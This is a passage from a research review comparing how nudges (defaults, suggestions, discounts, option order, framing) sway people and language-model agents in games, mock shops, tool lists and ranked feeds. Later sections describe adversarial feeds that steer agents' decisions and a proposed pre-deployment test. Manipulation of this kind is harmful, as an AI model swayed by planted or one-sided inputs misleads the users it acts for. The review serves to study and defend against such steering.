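More recent reviews have not made it much easier to predict which nudges will work. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025), a post on a blog about workplace data, summarises a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses that together cover more than 1,600 studies. The average effect was small and positive, but indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. The researchers found no feature of a nudge or its setting that reliably predicted success. They also rated most of the 14 meta-analyses as low or critically low quality, so it is unclear whether successful nudges have nothing in common or whether the underlying work is too poor to show what they share.

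The effects of nudges can vary widely even when the nudges share a narrow purpose. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reviews nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their treatment. Across 37 studies, the average odds ratio was 4.17, which would raise the share of patients who have these conversations from, say, 20% to 51%. But a further study would be expected to find an odds ratio between 0.37 and 46.74, which would mean anywhere between a drop to 8% and a rise to 92%. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. A hospital considering such a nudge would have good reason to try it, but also to check the results on its own wards.

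### Defaults

Defaults deserve separate treatment because the evidence for them is better than for most nudges and because they matter so much in the research on agents. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68. By the conversion given earlier, that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.4, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 77%. This is a very large effect for a nudge, although almost a quarter of people would still choose something else.

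*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes three channels through which a default may work. One is endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Another is ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. The third is endowment, where people feel they already have the preselected option and are reluctant to give it up. The researchers expected defaults that used more of these channels to have larger effects. They found this for endorsement and endowment, but not for ease, which is a little surprising because most people would think of saving effort first.

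The effect varied widely between studies, and in some the default made no difference. Defaults tended to affect consumer choices more than environmental ones. The researchers suggest that this depends on how much people care. Few people have strong feelings about their search engine, so most keep the one that comes with the browser, but many have firm and conflicting views about the environment.

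Nudges vary widely in how well they work. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which the rate of organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where people are donors unless they object, though the countries may differ in other ways too. At the other extreme, *Meaningless Means #2* describes an experiment on economists travelling to a conference. When they had to opt in to a fee to offset the carbon emissions of their journey, 39% paid it, compared with 44% when they had to opt out.

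It is hard to tell how much publication bias has inflated the average for defaults. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the average for structural nudges from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise estimates, but they did not report defaults separately. Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for defaults, but they base it on Jachimowicz's meta-analysis, so it isn't independent support for that analysis. The case for defaults is more convincing where researchers followed a whole workforce through a policy change, as Madrian and Shea did with automatic enrolment, because the rise in participation they found doesn't depend on which studies journals chose to publish.

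Raising participation was meant to make people save more for retirement. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it did. The study covered nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation, in which an employee's contribution rises in steps unless the employee objects, or both. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR.

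In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic escalation of contributions added another 0.2%. The earlier estimate for enrolment was 2.2% (InvestmentNews, *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*). It was too high because it ignored several things employees did. Many left their jobs, often before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and withdrew a large share of the money in their accounts when they left. Many also refused escalation. Only 39% of those with escalation as their default accepted the first increase, and more opted out later, according to Laibson and Beshears's (2024) summary of their research.

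The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* shows how much these later decisions mattered. At firms that introduced both features together, new employees at first appeared to save an extra 3.5% of income compared with people hired before the change. Once the researchers accounted for what employees actually did, the difference was 0.8%.

The default worked well on the one decision it governed, but employees later made others that it didn't govern. Choi and Laibson still consider the policies worthwhile on balance.

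### What to ask of a claim about agents

The average effect of all nudges on people doesn't predict how well any one of them works, so a claim that agents are "more susceptible to nudges" than people means little unless we know which nudge the researchers tested. Researchers should compare an agent that follows a pre-filled number with people who see the same number, or at least with the human results for defaults, because almost any response to a default would look remarkable beside an overall average of 0.04 or even 0.43.

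If defaults move people least where they have strong preferences, the same may be true of agents. An experiment in which the agent has no reason to prefer any option could then overstate how much a default would affect an agent that has one. The pension research also gives a reason to track what the agent does after its first choice. An agent that accepts a safe default at one step might still reach the harmful outcome by another route later in the task, and an experiment that records only the first step would count this as a success.

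Research on agents can avoid one source of publication bias. A researcher can cheaply put the same choice to a model thousands of times, so the luck of small samples need not inflate the results as it did in the journals. But selective reporting can still mislead readers. Suppose a team tries twenty wordings of a default on each of five models and reports only the combination with the largest effect. That effect may be real and may recur every time someone repeats the test with the same wording and model. Readers will still get the wrong idea about the other 99 combinations, and a bigger sample would not correct it. They need to know everything the team tried, including the cases where the default did nothing or backfired.

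Effect sizes can mislead too. The Replication Index reanalysis traces the pasta study's d of 3.08 to how the researchers measured eating. Everyone who finished the pasta got the same score, so the scores varied very little, which inflates d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Repeated runs of a single model may vary much less than a group of people does, so even a modest change in an agent's behaviour could produce a very large d. Percentage points, reported with the baseline rate, are easier to compare.

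## Defaults, suggestions and highlighting: agents compared with people

Cherep, Maes and Singh made the most direct comparison of agents with people by having 14 language models play a game that psychologists had already given to people. Their initial workshop paper, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, tested only defaults. A 2025 preprint added other nudges, and the version published in June 2026 added more recent models.

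Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) used the game in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* to study how people choose when information is costly. The human data in the comparison come from their participants.

### The basket game

In each round, the player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table shows how many points a prize of each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30. The number of prizes of each type in each basket is hidden, ranging from 0 to 10 and averaging five. The player can uncover these counts one at a time, usually for two points each, and then picks a basket. The score is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent uncovering counts.

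Cherep and colleagues' preprint reproduces the instructions, which work through one round with five baskets and two types of prize. An A prize is worth 23 points and a B prize is worth 7. The player gives up six points to uncover three counts and learns that basket 2 holds four A prizes, basket 4 holds five A prizes and basket 3 holds three B prizes. The player picks basket 4, which turns out to hold four B prizes as well. The prizes are worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, and subtracting the six points leaves a score of 137.

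That is a poor score, because a player who picks a basket blindly gets 150 points on average (five prizes of each type, with values adding up to 30) without spending any. All three counts were average or worse, so the player spent six points without finding a basket that looked better than the two unexamined ones. A luckier player might have uncovered eight A prizes at the first attempt, in a basket worth about 8 × 23 + 5 × 7 = 219 points on average.

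Playing well mostly means looking at the most valuable prizes first and knowing when to stop. Cherep and colleagues report that the best strategy averages about 184 points, 34 more than a blind pick. Uncovering all 25 counts in a table with five baskets and five types of prize takes 50 points off the score.

### The nudges and the design

In the default games, the player receives an offer before uncovering anything, such as "Do you want to choose basket 3?" The reason given is that this basket pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable, which is true because the default always has the most prizes in total. A player who declines carries on as usual and can still pick that basket later.

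The nudge is closer to advice with a truthful explanation than to a default, because the instructions call the basket "recommended". It doesn't meet DellaVigna and Linos's strict definition of a default, because nothing happens in the game until the player accepts or declines.

A suggestion points to one basket and uncovers its highest count for free. An early suggestion comes at the start and points to one of six baskets at random. A late one comes after the player has chosen among five baskets, and offers a sixth. In both cases the suggested basket is no better on average than any other.

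Highlighting applies the discount mentioned earlier, one point instead of three, to a randomly chosen type of prize. In the last kind of game, six counts are visible from the start, and the researchers vary how useful those six are.

The models played in text, using a table with question marks in place of the hidden counts. They called tools to uncover a count, select a basket, or accept or decline the default. They got the same instructions, quiz and practice rounds as people, slightly reworded. The 14 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each played about 340 games with and without defaults, 320 for suggestions, and 300 each for highlighting and for the visible counts. The researchers repeated this with two other prompt styles, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one containing examples of games people had played.

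### How often people and models followed

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models significantly above people |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | Seven, at 94% to 100% |
| Early suggestion | 35% | At least eight |
| Late suggestion | 25% | Many, at 42% to 77% |
| Discount on a prize that isn't the most valuable | 57% | Eight, at 83% to 100% |

Without a default, people picked the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time. Offering it as the default raised that rate by 37 percentage points, which is by coincidence the same as the rise in pension participation that Madrian and Shea found. Most models also picked the basket close to 51% of the time without a default. When it was offered as the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini took it in 99% of games.

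The gap between people and these models looks small in percentage points but much larger in odds ratios. People were already at 88%, so no model could exceed them by more than 12 points. A rise from 51% to 88% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7, and a rise from 51% to 99% to one of about 95.

The other half of the models, including the strongest in the study (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), took the default about as often as people did. These four were also close to people on both kinds of suggestion, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro were close on poor discounts. So most of the models tested were more sensitive than people, but the best ones were not.

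Some models responded less than people to certain nudges. Late suggestions moved Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13% of the time and o3 Mini only 7%. When the discount fell on the most valuable prize, people started with that prize in 94% of games, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku accepted every default and, in the preprint, 99% of early suggestions, yet it almost entirely ignored a discount that would have helped it. A single "nudgeability" rating for Haiku would therefore be of little use, because it would hide these differences.

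### When following a default is an error

Cherep and colleagues say the 100% rates suggest "near-automatic compliance". They argue that a well-calibrated player would decide whether to accept a default based on how attractive the basket is. But accepting the default was usually a good decision in this game.

People averaged 161 points without the default and 175 with it. According to the preprint, the four models that accepted every default each averaged 179.5, within about four points of the preprint's optimum of 184. Their scores were identical because they took the same baskets and lost no points for looking. No model came close to the optimum without the default, and the best, GPT-5, scored 167.

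A fairer comparison is with a player who declines the offer and then searches, since that player still knows which basket holds the most prizes. Gemini 1.5 Pro played this way with the ordinary prompt. It declined every default, uncovered counts, and then picked the default basket about 90% of the time, averaging just under 176 points. Its checking was reasonable, but it mostly confirmed what the model already knew from the offer, and it lost slightly more points than it gained. The four-point difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the models that accepted at once is within the margin of error, as is the difference between those models and people. The results therefore don't show that accepting every time beats a more selective approach, but they don't suggest that it does worse either.

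Accepting a default can be rational. Chadd et al., in *Choosing to search choice with a default option*, point out that a default changes who searches, even among perfectly rational choosers, because only those who expect to gain more from searching than the default is worth to them will look further. A very high acceptance rate may then mean only that the default is good and searching takes a lot of effort.

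Whether a default is worth accepting depends on the prize values, which the player can see without spending points. Suppose the default basket holds five A prizes and nine B prizes, and another basket holds eight A prizes and three B prizes. If an A is worth 16 points and a B 14, the default is worth 206 points and the other basket 170. If an A is worth 23 and a B 7, the other basket is worth more, by 205 points to 178, and the player could have found it by spending ten points to look at the A prizes in all five baskets. A discerning player would accept the default quickly when the prizes have similar values and look further when one type is worth much more than the rest.

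Models that accept every default clearly aren't telling good defaults from bad ones. People accepted defaults less often than the most compliant models, but they don't seem to have been noticeably better at telling which were good. In the preprint's games, people accepted the default at the start about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

The default results are therefore weak evidence that agents choose badly. A model that accepts the default because it is worth taking and a model that accepts any default would both accept 100% of the time. To tell them apart, a researcher could make the default a random basket, or the one with the fewest prizes, and state the rule truthfully as before. A model that still accepted every time would be making a mistake. The study has no such condition, though its random suggestions come close.

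### Suggestions and discounts

A player who takes every early suggestion gets a random basket each time and averages 150 points, no better than a blind pick. People averaged 171 points without suggestions and between 171 and 174 with them, so following every suggestion would have lowered their scores by more than 20 points a game. Taking every default earned about 30 points more than a blind pick, so a high rate of following is much more worrying for suggestions than for defaults.

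A player can do well by accepting the suggested basket without looking further. If it has eight A prizes at 19 points each, with B prizes at 11, it is worth about 200 points on average. But if the free count is for a prize worth one point, it reveals almost nothing about the basket's value. People picked the suggested basket 35% of the time, about twice the one-in-six rate expected by chance. All eight models in the preprint picked it far more often than people did, from 62% of the time for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku.

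The scores suggest that this did harm. Five models matched people in games without suggestions but earned less than people in games with them: GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the weaker models earned less than people even without suggestions, so their low scores are little evidence of harm.

Late suggestions produced some of the clearest errors, because the player has already chosen a basket and may switch to a worse one. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o often made that switch. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistake was mainly that it seldom uncovered anything before choosing, so it had no particular reason to prefer its first basket. The other two had usually paid for information and then abandoned the choice they had based on it.

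Cherep and co-authors also count the very low rates at which o3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accept late suggestions as a kind of oversensitivity, because the timing of a suggestion doesn't change what the suggested basket is worth. Timing does affect what that basket is compared with, though. By the time a late suggestion arrives, a careful player probably holds a better-than-average basket, so a randomly suggested one will usually be worse. A rate of 7% or 13% may therefore be good judgement, and the human rate of 25% is not necessarily right.

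The discounts are hard to interpret because even an Econ would respond to them. The study counts starting with the discounted prize as optimal if that prize is the most valuable, and as suboptimal otherwise. In one table from the instructions, the prizes are worth 2, 18 and 10 points. If the 10-point prize is on sale, it costs one point to check how many of them a basket holds, and each one changes the basket's value by 10 points. Checking the 18-point prize costs three points, so it reveals only a 6-point difference for each point spent. By this rough measure, it makes sense to start with the discounted prize, but the study counts that as suboptimal. If the 2-point prize is on sale instead, starting there is a waste.

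Some of the responses counted as following a poor discount were therefore probably sound. Still, the value of the prize should matter, and it did for people, whose rate fell from 94% to 57% when the discount was on a less valuable prize. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with the discounted prize in 100% of the poor cases, GPT-5 Mini in 95% and o3 Mini in 93%, so a more valuable prize could have raised their rates little or not at all. These results are better evidence of indiscriminate following than the results for defaults, but weaker evidence than those for random suggestions.

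### Nudges designed to help

The games with six visible counts test whether a model can use good information when nobody recommends a basket. Callaway and colleagues used a theory of how people decide to work out which counts to show. The theory assumes that people use their limited mental effort well. They maximise the expected value of the final choice minus a penalty for the total mental effort, so they take another step of thought only if it seems likely to improve the choice by more than the added penalty.

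*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) describes the method in four steps. The designer first writes down the decision as a series of possible looks, each of which takes some effort and affects what the person believes. The designer then lists the changes they are allowed to make, and after that sets a precise goal, such as better choices for less effort. Finally, a computer searches the list for the change that would most benefit a simulated person. In this fairly simple simulation, the person picks at each step the look that would be most useful if they had to choose immediately afterwards.

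They tried this on 150 participants in a related game, in which players chose among six gambles and spent points to uncover the possible payoffs. The designer could reduce the points needed to uncover some payoffs, with a budget of six points per round. When the computer chose the reductions, players averaged 89.7 points, compared with 81.6 when the reductions were random. They made better choices and also used slightly fewer points to uncover payoffs. The method needs a detailed model of how the person decides, which is available in a game like this but seldom in real life.

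In the basket game, three of the six visible counts are always random. The other three are random as well, or the most extreme values in the table, or the ones the computer picks. People's average score rose from 163 to 170 to 175 across the three versions. Many models improved in the same order:

| Player | Random counts | Extreme counts | Computer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
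| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| o3 Mini | 168 | 174 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

These gains can't come from obedience, because no basket was preselected or suggested. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted every default, made some use of better information. Cherep and colleagues also used records of the models' play to design visible counts for them, but for the stronger reasoning models these worked no better than the counts designed for people. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to help agents choose well, because showing the most useful facts seems to help both people and capable models.

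GPT-4o Mini is the exception, scoring between 130 and 138 whichever counts were visible. That is worse than picking blindly, because it spent so much on uncovering more counts. Yet it scored 179.5 in the default games. This contrast is stronger evidence of blind compliance than its 100% acceptance rate, since it suggests that the model did well with the default only because accepting it avoided a search.

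Scores can also be misleading. Someone who tested the models only in games with a default would find GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini exactly equal. In an interview with Dolan, Cherep said the most surprising result was that models often differed more in strategy than in outcome. A safety test in which the safe option is always the default could have the same problem, because a model that detects the danger and a model that accepts any default would both pass.

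### Step-by-step prompts and human examples

Prompting the models to reason step by step did little to change how often they followed the nudges, and neither did showing them a dozen games that people had played. With these examples, though, GPT-4o uncovered about as many counts as people did in the suggestion games, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which otherwise declined every default at the start, accepted some.

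GPT-4o Mini still often uncovered whole rows or columns, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku still favoured the baskets on the left, although position had nothing to do with value. Letting models with built-in reasoning think for longer can bring them closer to human rates, but this takes considerable computing, and adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't have the same effect.

### How far the comparison reaches

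The human figures come from one set of experiments with very small stakes. Thirty points were worth one cent, so a person who scored 175 earned about six cents, and the default was worth an extra half cent per game. Some people may have accepted the default to save time, and others may have declined it because searching was more interesting. The human rates of 88% and 35% could easily have differed with higher stakes or a different group, and so could the number of models that exceeded them.

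*Nudges for Thinkers* argues that people are active thinkers who help determine how a nudge affects them, contrary to the common picture of them as lazy and passive. If so, the human rates partly reflect how these players interpreted this game and the reasons it gave them. The rates are still useful for comparison with agents, but they don't measure a fixed human susceptibility to nudges.

The results for models are also limited, because the newest ones in the study, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025. These two were "not significantly different" from people, but a few hundred games can be too few to detect a modest difference. The problem may not disappear as models improve, since GPT-5 Mini, which belongs to the same generation as GPT-5, still responded more strongly than people to defaults, early suggestions and poor discounts. Companies that run agents in large numbers have good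 reason to use small, cheap models like it.

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that a stylised text game can't show how large these effects will be in practice. They report similar sensitivity in a setting built from real data, and other researchers have found strong effects in simulated shops. In Halimeh and colleagues' simulated shop, agents that did no step-by-step reasoning chose the preselected product about 92% of the time. The default in the basket game was nearly always worth taking, and it came with a true explanation of how the researchers had picked it. Real sellers rarely explain how they choose what to preselect, and they may choose whatever earns them the most.

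## Option order and framing: how far they move agents

Every list has an order and every option has a description, whereas a designer has to add a default or a suggestion. If all models favoured the same place in a list, an overseer could make an agent safer by putting the safe tool there. In the basket game, two of the weaker models favoured the baskets on the left, which hints at such a preference.

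### Position effects in people

Among people, the advantage of coming first seems to depend on how much there is to look through. In ABxLab, the shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, 30 people each chose between two products 50 times. The product they viewed first gained only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Cherep and colleagues also cite two-item experiments in which the first item had an advantage of around 30%, and other experiments in which later items did better.

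Longer lists produce a clearer pattern. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares language models with people in Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which participants chose from 48 songs. When the songs were in random order and nobody could see others' choices, position affected people more than it affected most of the models, plausibly because few people go through all 48.

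In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared records of human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by agents running on five models. The agents looked at more products than people did. People and agents were both less likely to inspect products further down the list, but rank affected the agents less. The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle, a pattern Wadi and Ma did not find in people.

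### Why a model might favour a place

An agent that has read every option can still favour one because of its position. Models make uneven use of long texts and often neglect the middle, which may explain Wadi and Ma's result. They also learn from human writing, which often lists the most important item first, so they could plausibly pick up a preference for first items. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the timing of a question affects whether early or late evidence counts for more, and that this effect differs between many models and people.

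Position can also break ties. If two options are identical, the model still has to name one, and a very slight lean toward one position may decide which. Many experiments magnify such leans by setting a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. When a choice depends on one word, a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. A lean of 60% to 40% has odds of 1.5, which become about 58, so the model gives the favoured answer 98% of the time. At temperature 0 it gives that answer every time. A group of people with the same average lean would still split 60 to 40.

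This calculation is only a rough guide for agents that write out their reasoning first, but it suggests that a 90-point position effect doesn't necessarily reflect a preference nine times as strong as a 10-point effect does.

### Separating place from preference

Researchers had noticed by 2023 that shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question could change a model's answer. Careful experiments now routinely vary the order.

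Suppose an agent has to use one of two calendar tools, A and B. It picks A 70% of the time when A is listed first and 40% of the time when A is listed second. Someone who tests only one order will conclude that the agent prefers whichever tool is listed first. If each tool comes first in half of the runs, the agent picks A 55% of the time, so it slightly prefers A. The position effect is the difference between 70% and 40%, or 30 percentage points.

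Randomising the order makes the comparison fair to the two tools, but it doesn't improve the agent's individual choices. If the agent always makes the same choice when given the same request and tool order, it must choose whichever tool is listed first for at least 30% of requests, so the random order decides which tool those users get.

With more than two options, researchers can balance positions by rotating the list. *BiasBusters* (2025) gives models a choice of five interchangeable tools and runs each request five times, shifting the list by one place each time so that every tool appears once in each position. Each tool still keeps nearly the same neighbours, which a full shuffle would avoid.

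### Eight products on a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomised positions and badges, varied other attributes, and recorded nearly 4,000 choices by each of three models.

They then fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score by adding up contributions from its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. A product's chance of being chosen is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the exponential by about 3.4. Their estimates imply the following chances if all eight products were identical, when an agent without position effects would pick each one 12.5% of the time:

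| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

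All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 chose products in the top left corner far more often than those anywhere else, while Claude chose them slightly less often than average. A product that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double in price and keep its share of Claude's and GPT-4.1's purchases, but with Gemini its price could rise by only 17%.

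Badges had more uniform effects. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the rate to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9% for all three. This behaviour is sensible if the shop's recommendations are usually informative, but in the experiment the badges were random.

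Allouah and colleagues also replaced the page with a plain text list, as a shop might supply to agents directly. Position still mattered, so the effect doesn't come only from how models read images. The favoured positions changed, however. Claude now favoured the first product, as GPT-4.1 did, while Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect in either format.

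### Two products in two tabs

ABxLab tests many more models but gives them fewer options. The software sits between an agent and a shopping site and alters the pages before the agent receives them. Cherep and colleagues opened two product pages in separate tabs and asked the agent to put the better product in the basket. They tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, and in some runs added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too.

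The table gives the position effect for some of the models. A positive number means the agent was more likely to choose a product it had viewed first.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs (points) | Equal rating and price (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +8 | −14 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −2 | −35 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | −44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −47 |
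| People | +4 | not tested |

With ordinary pairs, only four of the 17 models had a position effect that chance couldn't easily explain. When the ratings and prices were equal, 13 did, so position mattered most when the agent had little else to go on. Twelve of the 13 favoured the product they viewed second. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which chose the first product about 96% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini leaned towards the second.

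Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive than people to nearly everything they varied. A higher rating made people only 5 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 30 to 80 points for most models. The people's weaker response to ratings isn't obviously better, since someone who asks an agent for the better of two products would probably want it to take ratings into account. The human group was also small, and its responses to order, rating and price were too weak to distinguish from chance.

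Position and the added lines gave no true information about the product, so their effects are better evidence of a weakness. When rating and price were equal, the added lines shifted the choices of 14 of the 17 models, by 56 points on average for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 for GPT-4o. The strongest effect came from a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. That claim also accounted for much of the human response.

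This effect depended on what the agents were told about the user. When Cherep and colleagues told them that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the added lines had almost no influence. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the lines determined nearly every choice, and price and rating hardly mattered. Instructions thus seem to work well against endorsements, though they did little to reduce the effect of position in Allouah and colleagues' shop.

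### Lists of tools

An overseer has more control over a list of tools than over a shop, so the order of tools matters more for oversight. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model two tools that did the same thing and had the same description. Both models used the one listed first more often.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect in newer models. Given two identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each picked the first about 86% of the time and the second 14%. In a smaller exploratory test, DeepSeek-V3 and several OpenAI models also favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time.

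Wang's results show that even for one model choosing between two tools, the content of the listings can change both the size of the gap and which position is favoured. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap fell from 72 points to 47 when the tools were equivalent but had different descriptions. It fell to zero when one tool plainly couldn't do the job, for example because it didn't cover the right region. When one tool had a numerical limit too low for the task and also came with sales language, the gap reversed to −71, meaning the model strongly favoured whichever tool came second.

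It is hard to say that any model has a favourite position, because the preference can change with the layout. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column on a page, the first item in a text list and the first of two tools, but leaned towards the second of two browser tabs. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns on a page, the first item in a text list and the second tab. An overseer who wants to steer an agent through option order would have to test the exact model in the exact layout, and test again whenever either changed.

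### The first offer to arrive

The order in which options arrive has a more consistent effect. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, assistants search for businesses for customers and receive proposals from them. A business's position in the search results had a fairly modest effect on the assistants' choices, but they overwhelmingly took the first proposal they received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time, and later proposals often won between 0% and 7% of the business.

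These assistants mostly stopped before they had anything to compare, much like people who read only the top of a list. A simple remedy is for whoever runs the market to hold all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order. The agent would still show any position bias it has when options arrive together, but businesses would gain nothing by answering a few seconds sooner.

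### What an agent reads, and in what order

Agents also base decisions on search results, social media posts and stored documents, which another system has chosen and ranked. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026) reports 2,785 decisions by four open models, each made after the agent scrolled through posts for ten turns. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of runs in which the agent made a particular decision from 5% to 100%. The study varied which posts the agent saw as well as their order, and the opposing feeds also differed in style and source, so the results don't isolate the effect of ranking, although the study presented them as evidence of its power.

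A revised version separates these influences. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) drew all posts from one pool about remote work, balanced for strength of opinion and heated language. Each agent read 50 posts and then recommended a policy for a company. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, recommended remote work in all 50 runs after a balanced feed. After a feed of 40 pro-office posts and 10 neutral ones, it recommended a mix of home and office work in 34 of 50 runs. When Usman kept the balanced set of posts the same and changed only whether the pro-office or pro-remote posts came last, the results differed by about 3 runs in 50, well within chance. The other model in this test, Gemma 4-e4b, recommended the mix in all 300 runs, whatever it read.

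Usman tested pure order on only two small models, so other models may well respond to it. The contrast between order and selection is still informative, because a ranking system usually does both at once, and in this case the selection of posts produced nearly all of the effect. Selection changes the agent's evidence, so it isn't a nudge in the sense of presenting the same options differently. An agent ought to respond to evidence, but here it treats a biased sample as though it were a fair one. A warning that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have favoured one side didn't reliably help.

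The newer models were harder to move. In three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent running on GPT-5.6 models, 45 one-sided documents produced no shift that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some shifts did appear, so the result doesn't prove that these agents are immune.

Because models differ so much, Usman proposes a short test to run before deployment. The tester gives the agent five documents favouring one side, then five matching documents favouring the other, and measures the difference in its decisions. In 18 combinations of model and decision not used to design the test, this difference closely tracked the effect of 45 different documents, with a rank correlation of 0.855. The test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations with sizeable effects and raised no false alarms, but it missed the other 4, so it is better at finding problems than at ruling them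 out. An overseer could use a similar test, changing only the order, to check whether a particular agent has a position effect worth worrying about.

### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

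The two descriptions give the same outcomes, and both programmes save 200 people on average. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the second. Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risks when they expect a gain and take risks to escape a loss. According to *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, later reviews confirmed the framing effect and found it moderate in size.

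*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked which information people opened while working on the disease problem. They opened much the same information in both versions, even where the wording changed their choices. This suggests that framing affects how people weigh information more than what they notice, so an agent that reads everything may still be swayed by framing.

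The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles. A language model trained on them may therefore repeat the famous human answers when tested, even if it has no general tendency to respond to gains and losses as people do.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test of a decision model called Jev on an original and an edited version of a gain-loss problem. In the original, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by an average of 34 points, the same direction as in people. In the edited version, it lowered that probability by about 11 points. The reversal may have occurred because the original's familiar wording prompted a familiar response. However, the test covered only one model and one edit, and the edit could have changed something else that affected Jev's response.

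In the same experiment, the size of the framing effect depended on the measure. The probabilities moved by 34 points in the original version, but Jev's choices hardly changed. It picked the certain option in all 500 runs with gains and in 485 of 500 with losses. The 15 exceptions all occurred when the risky option came first, so option order also had a small effect.

### Framing in games and advice

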